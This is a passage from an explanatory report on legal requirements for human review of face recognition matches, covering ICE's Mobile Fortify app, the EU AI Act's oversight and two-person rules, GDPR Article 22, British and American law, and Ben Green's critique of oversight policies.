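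Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for security. It disagreed with the allegations and said it had piloted the technology in a limited number of stores and stopped before the investigation began. Because the case settled, no court tested the FTC's account.

### Immigration officers and Mobile Fortify

US immigration officers began using a phone app called Mobile Fortify in 2025. An officer photographs someone's face, and the app searches government records for a name and immigration status. The officer may then decide on the spot whether to detain the person, whereas the Fargo detectives had weeks to check a lead.

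Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, told 404 Media in October 2025 that officials from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had described an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He said they had also told the committee that an officer could ignore evidence of American citizenship, including a birth certificate. This is a political opponent's account of what officials said, not the text of an official rule.

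If officers do work this way, they are giving a match far more weight than the Florida sheriffs would. A birth certificate can be forged or belong to somebody else, but it doesn't depend on the person's face, so it could expose a false match. An officer who sets it aside is still involved in the decision but can no longer correct this kind of mistake.

The app has made at least one such mistake. In January 2026, 404 Media reported a border official's testimony that officers had scanned a detained woman in Oregon twice and received two different names, both wrong. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs ICE, says the app uses a deliberately high matching threshold. That should make false matches rarer, but also harder for an officer on the street to spot.

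## What does the law require of the human check?

European, British and American rules require a human check on many face recognition decisions, but none of the main ones sets a minimum share of false matches that the person must catch. Most require a trained person with the authority to overrule the machine. The most detailed rules, in the European Union's AI Act, don't apply until December 2027, and they leave out ordinary passport gates.

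### Awareness of automation bias

The AI Act became law in 2024, and most of its duties apply to uses of AI that it lists as "high-risk". The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias.

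Being aware of the machine's influence is a weak defence against it. In one of the face-matching experiments, volunteers' judgements still shifted towards the machine's labels after the researchers had told them to ignore the labels.

The Act also gives this duty to the company that develops the system, although the bias arises among the staff of the agency that uses it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this doesn't fit the psychological research, which traces the bias to people's motivation and workplace as well as to the software's design. A developer can put a warning on the screen but can't give a border officer more time for each face. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the agency has a separate duty to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include enough time,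 but the text doesn't say so.

Laux and Ruschemeier add that the awareness duty will be hard to enforce, because for many decisions nobody knows what the unbiased answer would have been. Face matching is an easier case than most because an agency can plant errors and measure how often its reviewers miss them, but Article 14 doesn't require it to.

### Two people for some matches

Article 14 has a stricter rule for *remote biometric identification*, which means identifying people by comparing them against a database without their active involvement, usually at a distance. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, so one objection is enough to prevent action.

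How much the second person's check adds depends on how regulators interpret "separately". An introductory passage of the Act, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to hide the machine's answer from either person, or the first person's answer from the second.

Police, border, migration and asylum authorities don't need two people to confirm a match if EU or national law exempts them because the requirement would be disproportionate. A shop that watches customers through cameras can't use this exemption, but these authorities can, even where a false match could lead to someone's detention.

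The list of high-risk uses, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, excludes one-to-one verification, meaning systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) apply this exclusion to a gate that compares a traveller's face with the passport chip. If the gate also compares the face with a criminal database, such as Interpol's, the draft treats it as remote identification.

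That example is hard to reconcile with another in the same draft, in which people enter a fenced event through a face scanner that checks them against a terrorism watchlist. The Commission says this isn't remote, because they knowingly stand in front of the scanner, but a traveller at a gate also does that. Perhaps the difference is that the traveller knowingly takes part only in the passport check. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy (2026).

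More duties might apply to a gate that works without a passport. The Act has a separate high-risk category for identifying people at borders, and the European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* page includes live face recognition that compares camera feeds with databases and returns identities to an operator. If an EU airport introduced gates that searched a gallery of faces, as Britain's new ones may do, Article 14's general duties would probably apply, but the two-person rule would apply only if the search also counted as remote.

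### When police want a name

A police search with a picture from a security camera is a clear case of remote identification. The European Commission's *Biometrics* page gives the example of identifying a suspected burglar from a camera on private property. The draft guidelines exclude a search with a photo that officers took of an arrested suspect, because the suspect took part, although such a search can still return a lookalike.

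Article 26 bars police from basing a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the output of such a search. They must record each use in the police file and submit annual reports. To search for a particular suspect, they also need authorisation from a court or similar body no later than 48 hours after starting.

The authorisation rule has a large exception for the "initial identification" of a potential suspect. The draft guidelines distinguish between identifying a person and locating a suspect. After a stabbing, for example, police could compare a picture of the attacker with their databases without authorisation, but they would need authorisation to track an already identified suspect through footage from other cameras. The searches that led American police to Angela Lipps and Robert Dillon were attempts to identify an unknown person, so this rule would not have required a judge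 to approve them.

The ban on relying solely on the match would still have applied. The Commission suggests, as an example of further analysis, checking whether the person was somewhere else at the time. Lipps was eventually cleared by bank records that showed this.

### What the 2026 changes did

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law known as the AI Omnibus came into force, as the law firm White & Case reports in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The Omnibus postponed the rules for the uses described here to 2 December 2027. Its text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves Articles 14 and 26 unchanged.

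The rules will apply to systems already in use by December 2027 only after a significant change in their design. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, so a police force that installs a search system in November 2027 could use it for more than two and a half years without following Article 14. Private companies have no final deadline for these older systems.

This could discourage owners from upgrading. If a new matching algorithm counts as a significant change, installing it would trigger the new duties, even though replacing old software is one of the simplest ways to reduce errors.

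Some parts of the Act already apply. Since February 2025 it has banned most live face recognition by police in public places. Organisations must also take measures to help their staff understand the AI systems they use. This duty should cover officers at passport gates. Under the Omnibus, organisations don't have to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

### When a score is already the decision

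Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and laws that contain safeguards. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can at least ask for human intervention, give their side, and contest the decision.

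In a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness, the EU's highest court considered how much a human has to contribute to a decision. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the company how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method only in broad outline and said that its customers made the decisions.

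The CJEU (2023) ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the score played a "determining role" in whether the person got credit. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. That court had also warned of a gap in protection, because the bank would have a duty to explain the score but lack the information to do so, while SCHUFA, which had that information, would have no such duty.

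A company that checks faces for banks or employers is in a similar position to SCHUFA. If its customers nearly always reject people who fail the check, the failed check could itself count as the decision. When the software and the officer belong to the same agency, a more direct argument is that an officer who approves every result contributes nothing, so the decision is still based solely on automated processing. The court didn't rule on either situation, and Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, stresses that the judgment rested on a factual finding about how banks behaved.

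Someone who challenged a face match would therefore need evidence of how officers behave, and how often they agree with the machine is a poor measure. Suppose 10 of 10,000 matches are false. An officer who never looks at the faces agrees with all 10,000, and a perfect reviewer agrees with 9,990, or 99.9%. A test with 100 planted false matches would easily reveal the officer who never looks. That officer would accept all 100, while a reviewer who catches 79% would accept about 21.

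The effect on the person also has to be serious. A traveller who waits two minutes for an officer probably has no claim under Article 22, because the delay is short and the officer makes a fresh decision. Someone who loses a pension or a job after a failed face check has a much stronger claim.

The GDPR doesn't cover police investigations. A separate EU directive on law enforcement bars police from making adverse decisions based solely on automated processing, unless a law allows them and provides safeguards that include human intervention.

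### Britain's stricter rule for biometric data

Britain is outside the AI Act and has its own version of the GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Article 22 of that version, and the new rules have applied since early 2026. Organisations can now automate most significant decisions if they tell the people affected, let them respond, offer human intervention and allow them to contest the result.

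Tighter limits remain for decisions based even partly on sensitive data, which includes biometric data used to identify someone. An organisation can fully automate such a decision only if the person explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or has a basis in law. A delivery company that suspends couriers for failing selfie identity checks would have to meet one of these conditions or involve a human.

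Under the 2025 Act, a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". This is a better test than whether a human was present, because an officer who approves every match without looking would fail it. But the Act doesn't specify how long a reviewer needs or how many false matches they should catch. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

Similar rules apply to British police when a decision has an adverse effect. They include no general requirement for two people to confirm a match.

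### American rules on agencies and arrests

In the United States, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued guidance to federal agencies in April 2025, in memorandum M-25-21, on "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects. Agencies must test such a system and assess its impact before using it. They must also monitor it, train its operators, maintain human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, but their chief AI officers can waive requirements.

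An immigration officer who detains someone mainly because of a match on a phone seems to fit that definition. The memorandum doesn't bind a city detective, who has to follow state law and the Constitution. The federal judge in the Osorio case considered it unconstitutional to arrest someone on an uncorroborated match.

Several states have gone further. A 2020 Washington law bars police from using a match as the sole basis for probable cause, the standard for an arrest. It also requires decisions with legal effects to be reviewed by a trained person who has the authority to change them. Maryland's 2024 law requires police to support a match with additional, independently established evidence.

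Police can easily satisfy a ban on using the match as the sole basis by adding a photo lineup, even though the witness may only repeat the software's mistake. The word "independently" in Maryland's law could prevent this if courts apply it to lineups built around a match. The rules in Detroit and Indiana address lineups directly.

Virginia took another approach in 2022, when it barred police from including a match in a warrant application. The ban prevents a judge from giving too much weight to a "93% match". But a judge who doesn't know that software found the suspect can't tell that a witness's identification is weaker than it looks.

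### One gate and one search

The table compares a passport gate, which checks a face against the passport's chip, with a police search that uses a picture from a security camera.

| | Passport gate | Police search |
|---|---|---|
| EU, December 2026 | Help staff understand the system; GDPR limits if a refusal has serious effects | Help staff understand the system; no adverse decision by software alone unless a law allows it |
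| EU, once the high-risk rules apply | Nothing more | Competent overseers; two people, unless a law exempts police; no adverse decision on the match alone; a record in the police file |
| Britain | Limits on significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Similar limits on adverse decisions |
| United States | The federal memorandum, if the match is a principal basis for a serious decision | Probable cause for an arrest, and state law where there is one |

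None of these rules generally requires an officer to review the people a gate accepts. The AI Act excludes verification on the stated ground that it is likely to have only a minor impact on people's rights. This is reasonable for a gate with an officer beside it, but less convincing for a one-to-one check that decides whether somebody can collect a pension. The Act separately classes systems that evaluate people's eligibility for benefits as high-risk, but it isn't clear that confirming a claimant's face counts as evaluating eligibility.

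### Do oversight rules excuse flawed systems?

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, argues that rules like these can do harm. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022) examines 41 policies from around the world.

He argues from the premise that governments allow risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them. This describes much of the law above, although oversight is rarely the only condition. The American memorandum, for example, also requires testing.

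The next premise is that this condition protects the public only if people can notice and correct the algorithm's mistakes. That is true of a reviewer whose job is to catch false matches, but people also have a right to human intervention for reasons other than accuracy. On appeal, a person can hear the reasons for a decision, provide new evidence and get an answer from an official who is responsible for it. The British woman whose immigration record showed her husband's face needed someone with the power to correct the record, even if that person was no better than the software at comparing faces.

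Green also criticizes review after the fact. Appeals are a poor substitute for catching false matches in the first place, because the person harmed has to know about the decision and have the means to fight it. Pa Edrissa Manjang needed a regulator, a union and lawyers to challenge Uber. If an impostor gets through a gate with someone else's passport, the passport's owner may never find out.

Green argues from the research that people can't provide effective oversight. In 2025 he added that reviewers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases, as quoted by Hindi (2025) in *Green*. For face matching, the claim that people can't do it is too strong. Untrained volunteers who didn't see the machine's answer caught most false matches, though they also rejected many correct ones. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that people oversee badly under the conditions agencies usually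 give them.

An agency can test how well its reviewers perform before it starts using a system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that an officer is trained and can overrule the machine, but measuring how many false matches the officer catches takes an experiment.

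Suppose a regulator required reviewers to catch at least 70% of false matches. If they caught 158 of 200 in a test, the estimate would be 79%, give or take about 6 percentage points, and they would pass. If they caught 16 of 20, the margin would be about 18 points, too wide to tell whether they met the requirement. The agency would also have to repeat the test later, since reviewers may come to trust the machine more after months of correct matches.

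This reply supports much of what Green proposes. He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that their form of oversight works. The public would then have to approve the plan before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

Green concludes that oversight rules make flawed systems look legitimate and let agencies and vendors avoid blame. Organisations do cite human checks in their defence. Uber told reporters about its "robust human review", and Fargo's police chief pointed out that a prosecutor and a judge had approved the warrant for Lipps. But neither example shows that the organisation would have given up face recognition if the law had not let it rely on a human check. Without any oversight rule, some organisations might have used the software with no check. Green's conclusion is most persuasive for rules that require only that a reviewer be present,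 and much less persuasive for a rule that makes an agency prove its reviewers catch mistakes.
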